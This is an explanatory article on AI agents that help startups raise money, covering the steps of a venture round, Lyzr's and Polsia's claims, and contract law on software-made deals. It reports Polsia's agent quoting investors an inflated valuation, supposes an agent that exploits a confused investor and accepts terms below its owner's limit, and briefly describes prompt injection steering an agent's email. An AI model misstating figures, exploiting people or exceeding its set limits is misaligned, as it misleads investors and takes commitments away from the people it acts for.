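# AI agents that raise capital and manage money: authority, approval and legal responsibility

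## How a company raises money, and which steps an AI agent can take

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as sending messages or payments, to achieve a goal. Companies raising money have begun to use AI agents to write to investors, answer their questions and prepare the documents. In *Polsia*, a Pulse 2.0 article on the AI company Polsia's $30 million funding round, founder Ben Cera says the company's own product ran the data room (the shared folder of company documents) and the back-and-forth with investors over their checks, and that he joined the final calls.

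Software that can write a good email to an investor can, with about the same skill, write one that accepts an investor's offer. The consequences are very different because of what a company sells when it raises money and when in the process it gives something up.

The word "agent" causes confusion because computer scientists and lawyers use it differently. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) collects seven definitions from computer science. The oldest, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it, which would include a thermostat. In law, an agent is a person or firm that acts on behalf of another, the principal, as an attorney does for a client. The law allows the agent to bind the principal, for example by signing a contract that the principal must honour.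 A founder who says "our agent handled the investors" may mean only that a program sent some emails. Whether a program's acts can bind a company is a separate legal question.

### What the investors buy

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. Take Larkfield Inc., a fictional Delaware corporation that wants $10 million from investors. It has 8,000,000 shares on a "fully diluted" count, which, as Silicon Legal's *Equity Financing Reference Sheet* (2025) explains, treats all options and convertible securities as if their holders had already turned them into ordinary shares. Larkfield proposes a valuation of $40 million before the new money arrives, its "pre-money" valuation. The rest is arithmetic:

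- price per share: $40,000,000 ÷ 8,000,000 = $5.00
- new shares: $10,000,000 ÷ $5.00 = 2,000,000
- investors' part of the company: 2,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 20%

After the investment, Larkfield has 10,000,000 shares and a "post-money" valuation of $50 million. The existing holders keep all their shares, but each share is now a smaller fraction of the company, which is called dilution. A founder with 6,000,000 shares goes from owning 75% of the company to owning 60%.

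A small change in wording can greatly change how much of the company investors get. If the $40 million were a post-money figure, the company would be worth $30 million before the investment, the price would drop to $3.75, and the investors would get 25%. The staff glossary of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the SEC (2024), gives a similar example, in which $250,000 invested at a $1 million valuation buys 20% of the company if the valuation is pre-money and 25% if it is post-money. So if an AI agent writes "we can accept a valuation of $40 million", it is unclear whether the investors would get 20% or 25%.

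The share count matters as much as the valuation. The National Venture Capital Association, the US trade body for venture investors, publishes the usual starting text for a first large round, *Term Sheet for Series A Preferred Stock Financing* (2020). That form includes the pool of shares for future employees in the pre-money valuation. Suppose Larkfield's investors ask for a new pool equal to 10% of the company after the round. The existing 8,000,000 shares must then make up 70% of a $50 million company, which gives a price of $4.375 per share. The headline valuation is still $40 million, but the existing holders bear all the dilution from the pool.

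Investors in such rounds normally buy preferred stock, which carries rights that common stock lacks. One is the liquidation preference, which entitles them to be paid before the common holders when the company is sold. In a simple version, the investors receive either their money back or their percentage of the sale price, whichever is greater. If a buyer later paid $30 million for Larkfield, the investors' 20% stake would be worth $6 million, so they would take their $10 million back and leave $20 million for everyone else. An AI agent can refuse to lower the share price and still concede a lot of money through clauses like this.

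### The steps of a round

Gunderson Dettmer's *Venture Financing Process*, a law firm's guide for founders, divides a venture round into the pitch, the term sheet, due diligence, contract negotiation, closing, and what comes after closing.

Outreach is the step that software does most easily. An AI agent can pick out suitable funds, build the slides and send several hundred messages in an afternoon. A first email doesn't give the recipient a right to buy shares, but US law governs offers of securities as well as sales. According to the SEC glossary, a business generally must register the offering or fit within an exemption before doing either. The content of the email matters too. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) describes a founder who hands market research, a prototype and the investor pitch to a team of AI agents. Kolt asks whether the agent that produced the glowing forecasts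 engaged in fraudulent misrepresentation.

Interested investors conduct due diligence, checking a company's claims before they invest. They may work from a standard checklist, request documents and meet the managers. An AI agent with access to the company's files can answer much of the checklist and fill the data room. The answers also matter for the contract. NVCA's *Series A Preferred Stock Purchase Agreement* (2024) contains a long list of representations, which are statements about the company that it promises are true, and a disclosure schedule for the exceptions. According to the drafters' notes, preparing and reviewing that schedule drives due diligence on both sides.

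The company makes some of those promises only "to the Company's knowledge". The form defines knowledge as what the officers actually know after reasonable investigation, plus what they would know if they did their jobs properly. Officers who let an AI agent answer four hundred questions therefore gain no protection by not reading the answers. The drafters also remark that venture investors do not expect to sue over statements made in good faith that turn out to be wrong, but it is unclear whether a statement that no person read before it was sent would count as made in good faith.

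If the investors are still interested, they propose a term sheet, a short, mostly non-binding document that sets out the investment terms before the full contracts. An AI agent can compare it with the standard form, work out who would own what, and write the counter-offer. Under the NVCA form, the term sheet is "not a commitment to invest", and only the confidentiality and "no-shop" provisions are binding. These are the first real commitments in the process. Under the no-shop, the company and its founders promise for a fixed number of days not to solicit or encourage offers from anyone else, and to tell the investors promptly about any enquiry. If Larkfield's founder accepts a term sheet on Monday and the outreach program is still sending pitches on Tuesday, Larkfield has broken the no-shop, even though nobody decided to break it.

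The non-binding part of a term sheet can also have legal and commercial force. In *SIGA v. PharmAthene* (2013), which the NVCA drafters cite, the Delaware Supreme Court enforced a duty to negotiate in good faith in line with a term sheet that was unsigned and marked "Non Binding Terms" on every page. The parties had separately agreed to negotiate in good faith. The drafters also list Massachusetts and Texas decisions that point the other way, so the choice of governing law matters. There is also commercial pressure to keep to the terms. The law firm McCarter & English (2020) advises companies to get the best terms they can at this stage, because anyone who departs from the term sheet later must justify it, for instance by pointing to something found in due diligence. A company would therefore find it hard to win back a point that its AI agent conceded in a "non-binding" exchange.

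Lawyers then draft the full contracts while due diligence continues. Gunderson Dettmer put this stage at three to four weeks for a quick early round and six or seven for a slower one. The stock purchase agreement covers the sale. The other contracts give investors information and approval rights, a say in who sits on the board, and a chance to buy shares that founders are selling or sell their own alongside them. Most deals start from the NVCA forms, five of which NVCA (2025) revised that October, so an AI agent can check a draft against a public standard. As NVCA notes, the parties usually sign on the day of closing. Until then the drafts bind no one, so anyone can back out.

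Before closing, Larkfield needs the approval of its board and its shareholders. It must amend its certificate of incorporation, the founding document it files with Delaware, to create the preferred stock. It must also collect waivers from anyone with a prior right to buy the new shares. An AI agent can draft the resolutions and follow up on missing replies, but only the directors and shareholders can vote.

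At closing, Gunderson Dettmer explains, the contracts take effect, the investors wire the money and receive their stock, and the term sheet no longer matters. Wilson Sonsini, a third firm, lists the certificates that accompany closing, including one from an officer and one from the company secretary. In the NVCA form, the chief executive or president certifies that the company's representations are true. The form accepts electronic signatures, so an AI agent with access to the chief executive's signing account could complete the most consequential step of the round as easily as it files a document. The contract also cancels earlier agreements between the parties on the same subject. If Larkfield's AI agent had promised a fund a board seat by email but the contract left it out, the fund would have trouble enforcing the promise as a term of the deal.

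The money goes to whichever bank account the company designates, so the message with the account number needs care. Afterwards the company updates its capitalization table, the list of who owns what, makes any securities filings and begins reporting to its investors. An AI agent can do most of this, and it can also pay the bills if it has access to the bank account. But the investors will have set limits on spending. The NVCA term sheet offers a list of decisions that need the vote of a director elected by the investors, including debt above a set amount outside the approved budget, changes in executives' pay, and the sale of important technology. A payment program that checks only the bank balance would not enforce these limits.

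### Four degrees of delegation

A company can hand over any of these steps to a greater or lesser degree.

| Degree | What the AI agent does | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|
| It drafts | Writes the email, the answer or the contract mark-up | Reads it, changes it and sends it |
| It sends | Writes to investors and answers them directly | Approves the facts and the recipients beforehand |
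| It negotiates within limits | Makes and answers proposals inside a set range | Sets the range and decides whether to accept the result |
| It commits | Accepts the term sheet, applies the signature or releases the payment | Sets the rules beforehand and checks afterwards |

Researchers have published several finer scales. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels by the user's role. At level 1, the user is an operator who directs everything. At level 2, the user is a collaborator who shares the planning and the work, and at level 3, a consultant whom the AI agent asks for advice. At level 4, the user is an approver who steps in only when the agent is stuck or needs a sign-off, and at level 5, an observer who can read a log and switch the agent off. These labels are easy to misread because in another scale, included in the survey *Defining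 AI Agents* (2026), the consultant is the AI. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt the scale used for self-driving cars, with levels from A.0, where the system has no autonomy, to A.5, where it performs every task without oversight.

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability, so even a very capable AI agent can be required to ask before each action. A better model is therefore not in itself a reason for Larkfield to let the software do more alone. Feng and colleagues consider level 1 well suited to high-stakes, expert work where a lack of human involvement could have legal consequences, and level 4 to large numbers of low-stakes choices. By that test, Larkfield could let an AI agent sort five hundred funds with little supervision, but the founder should decide whether to accept a term sheet.

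These scales do not match the four degrees neatly, because they measure how much the user takes part and capture little of what an action does to the company. An AI agent that compiles investor profiles overnight without supervision is highly autonomous, but it does not commit Larkfield to anything. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat an action's effect as a separate dimension, called efficacy, and contrast an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that executes them. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that whether a person must approve an action is a design choice, while whether anyone can undo it depends on the action itself. Larkfield can delete a draft, but once it sends an email it can only correct it. A no-shop lasts for its full term, and investors own the shares they have paid for.

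Feng and colleagues warn that an AI agent may not reliably recognise which actions are consequential enough to need approval. This is easier in a venture round than in most tasks, because lawyers have already identified the main ones, which are accepting the term sheet, voting, signing and releasing the money. The company can list these as reserved matters, meaning decisions that the AI agent may prepare but only named people may take. It can then put an approval point before each one, where the process stops until a person decides. Commitments that build up between these steps, through a forecast in a pitch or a concession in an email thread, are harder to deal with.

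Suppose Larkfield's AI agent writes to a fund: "Agreed, $10 million at $40 million pre-money, and we will stop talking to others for 60 days." Does that sentence bind Larkfield, the founder who switched the software on, or nobody? Did the agent exceed limits Larkfield had set, and does it matter whether the fund knew of them? Who had to approve the deal: the founder, the board or the shareholders?

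## Checking a claim that an AI agent raised the money

Whether an AI agent's message binds Larkfield depends on what the agent did, and a founder's claim that "our AI agent raised the round" is weak evidence of that. Two of the most publicised claims come from Lyzr and Polsia. Both companies sell AI agents, so they have a reason to exaggerate the software's role in a fundraise that also advertises their product. Exaggeration also carries legal risk. In 2025 US prosecutors charged the founder of the shopping app Nate with defrauding investors, alleging that people did much of the work he credited to AI.

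Five questions help to pin such a claim down:

1. Which steps of the round did the AI agent take?
2. Who set the terms?
3. Who signed?
4. What evidence exists besides the company's word?
5. Who checked the figures that the AI agent gave investors?

Public filings can show that a round happened and at what price. A Delaware company's amended certificate of incorporation is public and normally shows the price and preferences of the new stock. Companies that raise money privately also usually file Form D, a short notice telling the SEC how much they have sold, within 15 days of the first sale. Neither filing shows who wrote the emails to investors. To check that, you would need the message logs or an investor willing to describe the exchange.

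The last question is easy to skip, but an AI agent can repeat a company's figures exactly and still mislead if those figures are wrong or flattering.

### How Lyzr built Agent Sam

Lyzr, founded in 2023, sells software that large companies use to build their own AI agents. Its *How We Built Agent Sam to Raise $15M Series A Funding* (2025) describes how the company built an AI agent that answered investors' questions before formal due diligence.

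The builder and the finance chief began by spending several weeks going through past conversations with investors and collecting the common questions about finances, competitors, staff and sales. They answered each question with the specific figure, an explanation of the trend behind it and supporting data. They also wrote rules for questions the AI agent should not answer. In one example from *The Fundraising Agent Playbook* (Thomas, 2025), an investor who asks about individual customers is given only totals and referred to the chief executive.

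Lyzr then loaded these answers into a searchable store, together with its financial statements and projections. When an investor asks a question, the software finds the passages closest in meaning and passes them to a language model, which uses them to write a reply. With this method, called retrieval-augmented generation, the model doesn't have to rely on memory, but it can still misread the passages. Lyzr rejected GPT-4o because it sometimes invented financial data and mixed up different metrics, and Gemini 2.5 because its tone stayed too casual after repeated instructions. It chose Claude 3.7 Sonnet, partly because it was more cautious about information it was unsure of. Lyzr reports no error rates for these models, so an outsider can't tell how often Claude 3.7 Sonnet was wrong. Staff then tested the AI agent before any investor used it.

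According to Thomas, Agent Sam dealt with more than 30 investors, ten of whom reached due diligence, and handled 60 to 70% of the interactions. It did not negotiate the valuation, board seats, liquidation preferences, investors' rights to join later rounds, or the schedule on which founders earn their shares. Thomas quotes co-founder Anirudh Narayan as saying, "No one is writing a US$2 million check without talking to the founder." Agent Sam therefore reached the second of the four degrees of delegation, because it sent answers while people negotiated and committed.

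Lyzr's advertising is hard to reconcile with a playbook that leaves the last 30% of the process to people. *Agent Sam*, a listing on the new-product site Product Hunt, offers startups "a fully autonomous AI agent" for investor queries. In *We've raised $8M Series A to bring Agentic Operating System to Enterprises*, the company boasts of "No long investor calls."

### Lyzr's figures

On 22 July 2025 Lyzr wrote that Agent Sam had become the key to raising its $15 million Series A. Twelve days earlier, in a press release published by Journal of Cyber Policy as *Lyzr Flips the Script on Funding*, the company had said the round was still under way. In October, going by the date in PYMNTS's *Lyzr Valuation Jumps to $250 Million as Enterprises Deploy AI Agents*, Lyzr announced that it had raised $8 million. Thomas still gave the figure as $15 million in November. Most likely, $15 million was the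 target and nobody corrected the text, but a reader of the blog would have believed that Lyzr had raised almost twice what it announced.

Other figures are also inconsistent. Thomas credits Agent Sam with a 90% cut in time spent on repetitive questions, but a drop from more than 120 hours to 40, as Thomas reports, is a cut of about two-thirds. In one announcement of the $8 million round, Lyzr reports more than 1 million AI agents in production at its customers, but on another page about the same round it reports more than 120,000. An AI agent with both pages in its document store could retrieve either figure.

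A subtler problem is that a sample answer in the playbook presents one month's growth as a steady rate. It puts monthly recurring revenue at $125,000, "growing 35% month-over-month", and supports this with a rise from $75,000 in the first quarter to $125,000 in the second. The figures appear to be close to Lyzr's real ones, since $125,000 a month is the $1.5 million a year it showed investors. But 35% was the growth in a single month, when revenue rose from $92,000 to $125,000. If the quarterly figures are for the last month of each quarter, revenue grew by an average of about 19% a month. At 35% a month, it would have grown from $75,000 to about $185,000 in three months.

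Thomas writes that Lyzr fixed accuracy problems with live figures from Stripe, the payments company, and with "groundedness checks", which test whether an answer matches the source documents. These checks catch numbers that the model made up but not flattering numbers that a person wrote into the source, so someone still has to check the question bank.

### Did the $100 million round close?

Bloomberg Law's *Agentic AI Startup Lyzr Raises Funds at $250 Million Valuation* (2026) reported that Lyzr closed a $14.5 million round led by Accenture in March 2026, at a valuation of $250 million. By July Lyzr was seeking about $100 million at a valuation of roughly $500 million. The company said its AI agent had fielded questions from more than 130 investors and that investors had expressed about $400 million of interest.

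Reports conflict on whether the money arrived. On 9 July, *AI agent startup Lyzr reportedly raising $100M at $500M valuation* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) cited Bloomberg's sources as saying that Lyzr was still raising. The same day, *Lyzr used its own AI agent to help raise a $100mn round* (Dina, 2026) reported that the company described the round as "on track rather than closed". Two days later, *Lyzr AI Raises $100 Million Series B* (Chowdhry, 2026) reported that the round had closed. It quotes a LinkedIn post in which Lyzr says, "SivaClaw did not close the round either. People did." That wording implies a completed round, but the quoted text gives no closing date, lead investor or amount received. *Lyzr Used Its Own AI Agent to Raise $100 Million* (Ellison, 2026), an analysis online at the end of July, still described the round as on track, with no lead investor publicly named.

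No later report appears to establish whether the round closed, so it is safest to say only that Lyzr was raising it in July 2026. A Form D or an amended certificate would be better evidence than another article. The $400 million figure also calls for caution, because it is the company's own figure for investor interest, which does not commit a fund to invest.

Reporters differ on which software did the work. Dina calls it Agent Sam, while Chowdhry and Ellison call it SivaClaw, a successor built for this round. All three agree that it answered questions and drafted investment memos, and that people took over for the closing. Ellison says those people were the founders, Narayan and chief executive Siva Surendira. None of these accounts suggests that software set the price.

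### Polsia's shrinking claim

Polsia charges about $49 a month for AI agents that build and run a small business for the customer. Polsia's founder appears as Ben Cera in some places and Ben Broca in others. His descriptions of the fundraise became more modest over time.

Broca made the boldest claim on Product Hunt, while the round was still open. He wrote that he had given the AI agent his inbox for 14 days and that it was "replying to investors, negotiating term sheets, and handling support, all without me". At the time, Polsia claimed just over $450,000 in annual recurring revenue.

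In May 2026 the company announced that it had raised $30 million at a $250 million valuation, from investors including Sound Ventures and True Ventures. The announcement, as quoted by Pulse 2.0, no longer listed term sheets among the software's tasks, and it reported that Cera had joined the final calls. Unlike a founder who only signs finished contracts, one who joins the final calls can still argue about the price or refuse to give up a board seat, so a person could easily have set the terms.

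Cera gave the fullest account in an interview, GTMnow's *Inside the Company that Raised $30M at a $250M Valuation*. He planned the fundraise as marketing and called it a "stunt". Polsia still had about $1 million from an earlier round, and Cera thought people would talk about an AI agent raising money even if no money came. He connected the AI agent to his email account and told it to answer every message. A public dashboard with live customer numbers served as the data room, and investors could type questions, such as ones about customer retention, into a chat window. Cera tweeted about this and emailed a few investors. When more replied than he could handle, he picked some and met them in person. After that, "the deal went pretty fast". These investors ran background checks on him, and most of them knew his existing investors.

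GTMnow writes in its summary that the AI agent led investor calls. In the interview, Cera describes emails, a dashboard and a chat window, followed by meetings that he attended himself. He doesn't mention any call on which the AI agent spoke.

Cera says that while the AI agent was answering investors, it told them Polsia was raising at a $2 billion valuation. The transcript is machine-made and full of errors (it renders "Polsia" as "Porsche"), so the number may be wrong. If it is right, the AI agent quoted eight times the round's actual valuation of $250 million. If both are post-money figures, $30 million would buy 1.5% of the company at the higher valuation and 12% at the lower one. Cera treats the episode as good publicity because investors talked about the number. But it is poor evidence that the AI agent could negotiate, and his account includes no term that the AI agent proposed and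 an investor accepted.

### What Polsia's $10 million measures

The investors were also looking at Polsia's revenue, which Cera put at about $10 million a year. Sceptics challenged that figure, including an X user called Not On Ketamine, who published a critical report. The report is an allegation by someone whose identity and access to the data are unknown. In *Is Polsia a $250M Scam?*, an interview from late May 2026, Warner put the critics' points to Cera.

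Cera replied that $10 million is a "run rate", which Polsia calculates by projecting its revenue for the past 30 days over a year. The total includes subscriptions and one-off purchases of extra tasks, advertising and web domains. He said that Anthropic reports revenue in a similar way because it too has customers who pay by use. That is a fair defence of the term "run rate", but not of "ARR", which GTMnow uses in places for the same number, because ARR stands for annual *recurring* revenue and one-off purchases do not recur.

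Public numbers allow a rough check of the split. Warner counted 8,791 companies on the platform. If each paid $49 a month, base subscriptions would bring in

- 8,791 × $49 × 12 ≈ $5.2 million a year

or about half of the claimed figure. Some customers may have been on free trials and others may have subscribed to extra tasks, so the true share could be lower or higher. But a large part of the $10 million probably came from something other than the basic subscription.

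The annual figure depends on how Polsia counts that other part. If a customer pays $20 for a year's domain within the 30-day window and Polsia multiplies the full payment by twelve, the purchase adds $240 to the annual figure. Cera lists yearly domains among the revenue streams but doesn't say whether he adjusts for this.

Churn, the rate at which customers leave, is a bigger problem. Not On Ketamine put it at 48% a month. Cera did not really dispute this, telling Warner that about half of customers leave in the first month and, when he last checked, about half of the rest in the second. He considers that tolerable for a new kind of consumer product and says he has too little data to know what happens after the second month.

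If 1,000 customers join in the same month at $49 each, they pay $49,000, which annualises to $588,000. At Cera's rates, 500 of them pay in the second month and 250 in the third. Even if nobody left after that, the group would pay $196,000 over the year, a third of the annualised figure. To keep its total revenue up, Polsia has to replace customers as fast as they leave.

The fundraise brought in new customers. Cera told Warner that his publicity stunts cause big spikes in sign-ups, many of them from people who try the product and leave. He told GTMnow that "the more I tweeted about it, the more the numbers went up", and that more investors wrote to him as a result. The search for investors was therefore helping to increase the growth that investors saw, and a run rate calculated in such a month would include the new customers before most of them had left.

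The $10 million could still be correct as a run rate, but all this makes it a weak forecast of what Polsia would earn in a year. In August 2026, Journal du Net's *Il crée une entreprise de 10 millions de dollars* (2026) still gave the $10 million figure, now with 10,000 customers. Either revenue had stopped growing or the article was repeating an old figure.

### Should investors take their facts from the company's AI agent?

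Jeff Barnes, who runs the Angel Investors Network, argues that a company's own AI system should not be investors' main source of facts when they decide whether to put $100 million into the company, however good the AI is. "The entire premise of due diligence is independence," he wrote of Lyzr's round, in a passage that Ellison quotes. Ellison, whose byline reads "Forkast mind" and who may be an AI writer, adds that no outside auditor or law firm verified the figures SivaClaw gave.

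The obvious reply is that founders have always supplied the facts. The company writes the pitch, fills the data room and vouches for its statements in the purchase agreement. Due diligence is independent because investors check those facts afterwards. On this view, an investor is no worse off hearing the finance chief's prepared answer from Agent Sam than from the finance chief.

I think the reply is right about where the facts come from, but it misses some of what investors learn by talking to people. An investor who asks the finance chief, the head of sales and an engineer why customers leave can learn from the differences between their answers. An AI agent draws on one approved set of answers. Thomas counts this consistency as an advantage, and it is one for the company, but the investor loses a way to test the company's account. An error in the approved set can also reach all 130 investors.

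The investment memos are a more serious concern. SiliconANGLE describes them as documents that explain why a fund should back a startup. The people at a fund who examined the company usually write that memo for the partners who will vote on the deal. If they start from a draft by the company's AI agent, the company has helped write the fund's assessment of it.

Ellison also argues that the AI agent removes the pause in which a person at the company decides what to disclose and the pause in which the investor has time to become suspicious. The first complaint doesn't fit Agent Sam well, because people wrote its disclosure rules in advance. The second is plausible, although an investor can always slow down. Software also has an advantage, because a company will find it harder to disown a written answer to a precise question than a remark on a call. Thomas describes an audit trail for every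 conversation, and Lyzr's original design let investors export theirs.

The reply's greater weakness is that it assumes investors do check. *Due Diligence Dilemma* (2025), a law article on venture capital after the collapse of the crypto exchange FTX, describes pressure on funds to invest quickly and keep a reputation for being easy on founders. Many respond with "proxy due diligence", treating the presence of other reputable investors as a sign that the company is sound. Cera's remark that most of his investors knew his earlier ones fits that pattern, though the background checks show that his investors did not rely entirely on those connections. The AI agent's answers may go untested if each of 130 investors assumes that another has tested them.

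An investor can use the AI agent for quick answers and still check the underlying records. Agent Sam's live connection to Stripe provides a current number, but Lyzr's software chooses the query and labels the result. With a read-only login to the Stripe account, the investor could choose the query and label the result independently. For Polsia, the most useful document would be a table showing how many of each month's new customers were still paying one, two and three months later, which the investor could compare with the payment records. Calling customers chosen by the investor rather than the company would help with either business.

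## Working out whether a deal made by software binds the company

A company that uses an AI agent needs to know whether it must honour what the agent agrees to. The starting point in US law is fairly clear. Software cannot make a contract on its own behalf, but a company that uses software is generally bound by the deals that result. Cases are harder when the software agrees to something the company never wanted and the other side had reason to suspect that.

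### Why the law treats software as a tool

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) is the American Law Institute's summary of US agency law, and judges often follow it. Under it, a principal and a legal agent must both agree to the relationship, and each must be able to hold rights and owe duties, as people, companies and governments can. An AI agent can't hold rights or owe duties. It has no money to pay damages, and nobody can sue it for breaking a promise. In its commentary, the *Restatement* classes computer programs as "instrumentalities" of the people who use them. It adds that an unforeseen malfunction has the same legal consequences as the malfunction of any other tool.

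Kolt writes that a founder's investment agent would need to "consummate the deal" in a contract. That contract would be the company's, so the company would owe the shares and receive the money. Kolt also mentions the challenge of holding the founder vicariously liable, meaning liable for someone else's wrong. That problem is worst for wrongs like fraud, which depend on what somebody knew or intended. In contract law, by contrast, judges look mainly at how a message would appear to a sensible recipient, and an email from Larkfield's AI agent can look exactly like one from its founder.

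### What the statutes settle

Every US state except New York, which has its own law on electronic signatures, has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 (UETA). The Act defines an electronic agent as a program, or other automated means, that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic records "without review or action by an individual". Despite the name, the drafters' comments describe an electronic agent as a tool. An AI agent that sends emails, negotiates or makes commitments on its own meets the definition, but one that only drafts emails for a person to read and send does not.

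Under Section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person. The drafters explained that the necessary intention comes from programming the machine and putting it to use. Larkfield therefore can't escape a contract merely by showing that nobody at the company knew about it when its AI agent made it.

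Section 9 covers attribution, which means treating what a program did as the act of a particular person or company. An electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, and the other side may prove this in any way it can. In one of the drafters' examples, an owner programs a computer to order goods when stocks fall within certain parameters, and the purchase order counts as the owner's act. A message from a thief who stole Larkfield's email password would not be Larkfield's act.

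Prompt injection falls somewhere between the two. An outsider hides instructions in a document, and the AI agent reads and follows them. Larkfield's own program sent the resulting email, but the outsider chose its content. If the investor planted the instructions, it could hardly enforce the deal. If someone else did, the Act doesn't clearly settle whether the deal binds Larkfield. Larkfield could argue that the decision was never its own, and the investor could reply that Larkfield connected the program to its inbox.

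The rule on errors, in section 10, protects individuals who deal with Larkfield's AI agent more than it protects Larkfield. It lets an individual who makes a mistake in dealing with someone else's electronic agent undo the result if the program gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. The individual must report the mistake promptly, follow reasonable instructions about returning anything received, and have taken no benefit. The parties cannot contract out of this rule. If an investor types $100 million into Larkfield's chat window when she means $10 million, and the AI agent replies "Agreed" without asking her to confirm, she may be able to withdraw. If the AI agent makes the error, Larkfield must generally rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

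The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 contains a similar rule for interstate and foreign commerce. A contract can't be denied legal effect solely because an electronic agent took part in making it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. A court must still look to other law, usually state law, to decide whether the action is attributable to that person.

Both statutes are older than today's AI models. The UETA drafters assumed that a program could act only within its preset programming, though they also expected that AI might one day let programs learn and act autonomously. They suggested that courts could then interpret the definition of an electronic agent to reflect those abilities. An AI agent that writes its own counter-offers will test whether courts are willing to do so.

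In July 2024, the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting, written for uses that include AI and deals between machines (UN Information Service, 2024). The UN General Assembly backed it without a vote that December (*Model Law on Automated Contracting*, 2024). Neither step made it law anywhere, because a model law is a draft for national legislatures to enact. It is unclear whether any has done so. The "over one hundred jurisdictions" mentioned in the UN announcement are those that have enacted the commission's older texts on electronic commerce.

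UNCITRAL's Model Law expressly covers systems that operate in a "non-deterministic manner", meaning the same input can produce different outputs, as it often does with a language model. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing an automated action, that procedure governs. Otherwise the action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. A surprising outcome does not by itself prevent attribution.

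An optional article softens this. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the other side may not rely on an automated action if the company that used the system could not reasonably have expected the action, and the other side knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the company did not expect it. UNCITRAL put the article in square brackets, for states that want a rule on unexpected actions. UETA has no equivalent, so an American company whose system acts unexpectedly in this way has to argue mistake.

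### Quoine v B2C2: thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

The best-known judgment on mistake in contracts between programs is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also traded on it as a market-maker. (A market-maker keeps offering to buy and sell so that others can always trade.) One of its officers estimated that Quoine placed about 98% of the market-making orders on the exchange. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed its orders. The program lost its feed of outside prices, and the exchange's list of open orders thinned out.

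B2C2, another market-maker, traded on the exchange with software that a director, Maxime Boonen, had written almost alone. The software set its prices from the orders it could see. Boonen had foreseen that there might be too few orders, so he gave the software a fallback, or "deep", price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, compared with a market rate of about 0.04.

On 19 April the exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was Boonen's fallback price. In thirteen trades B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, compared with about 12 bitcoin at the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

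The majority held that the contracts were valid and that Quoine had broken its agreement with B2C2 by cancelling the trades. It did not matter that nobody had known the trades would happen or on what terms, because the parties had chosen to deal through programs. The judges drew on *Software Solutions Partners*, a 2007 English case in which insurers had to honour policies that a quoting system issued without their knowledge. The insurers had set the criteria in advance and invited brokers to use the system.

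Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake. At common law, a party that is wrong about a term of a contract can escape the contract if the other side actually knew of the error. Singapore also has a more flexible rule, under which it is enough that the other side ought to have known, provided it also behaved unconscionably. Applying either rule to B2C2 requires deciding what a company knows when a program does all its trading.

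The court examined the programmer's state of mind because B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning it always did the same thing given the same input. The judges asked whether Boonen, when he set the price, knew or ought to have known that only someone making a mistake would accept it, and whether he meant to exploit that mistake. They also considered anything that he or whoever was running the software learned up to the time of the contract. This prevents a trader who notices an error from leaving the program on to profit from it. The defence failed because Boonen had set the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 in unexpected conditions, and he knew nothing of Quoine's fault until after the trades.

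The argument about mistake also failed for a second reason, which matters more for a fundraise. The two customers had wrongly believed that the exchange would work properly. They were not mistaken about the price term, because their programs had bought at the price on offer. At common law, a mistake about surrounding circumstances does not undo a contract, even if the other side knows of it. The court cited an English case in which an employee settled a shipping claim after getting a date wrong. The other side noticed the error and said nothing, and the settlement stood.

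Jonathan Mance dissented. He would have allowed a court to undo the trades if any reasonable trader who learned of them would have seen at once that something had gone fundamentally wrong, an approach that protects people from absurd results. The majority thought it artificial to imagine the parties taking a last look at the terms, because they had chosen a way of trading that did not allow one and had not bargained for a right to review the results.

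The reasoning on contract formation carries over fairly well to an AI agent that runs on a language model, since it rests on the decision to deal through software. But the majority qualified it, saying that the parties were content to accept what their programs did at least while the programs stayed within their "programmed parameters". A plain-English instruction to an AI agent ("don't go below $36 million") is a looser parameter than a number in Boonen's code, and the agent can fail to follow it.

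The reasoning on knowledge in *Quoine* is hard to apply to AI agents. Boonen chose the figure of 10 bitcoin, and a judge could ask him why, but no one at the model developer, the software vendor or Larkfield chooses the words of a particular email. Each did some of the work that Boonen did alone, and perhaps none of them had the deal in mind. The trial judge in that case had already remarked that the law would need to develop for computers that could be said to have minds of their own.

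Suppose an investor misreads a share count, and Larkfield's AI agent writes in its working notes that the investor seems confused and that a quick acceptance would be favourable. If a human employee had written that, the law would normally treat the employee's knowledge as Larkfield's. The AI agent is not a legal agent, so that rule doesn't apply directly, and under the programmer test nobody knew about the mistake. A company would then be better off if its software noticed a mistake than if an employee did. A court would probably look for a way to avoid that result and could use the notes as written evidence, but *Quoine* does not provide a rule for doing so.

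### "We accept", at a price below the secret limit

Suppose Larkfield privately tells its AI agent never to accept a pre-money valuation below $36 million. Harrow Ventures, a fictional fund, sends a term sheet based on the NVCA form, offering $10 million at $32 million. At two in the morning the AI agent replies "We accept", above the founder's usual email signature. With 8,000,000 existing shares, the difference is:

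- at the secret limit: $36,000,000 ÷ 8,000,000 = $4.50 a share, which gives Harrow 21.7% of the company
- at Harrow's price: $32,000,000 ÷ 8,000,000 = $4.00 a share, which gives Harrow 23.8%

The existing holders would give up another 2.1% of the company.

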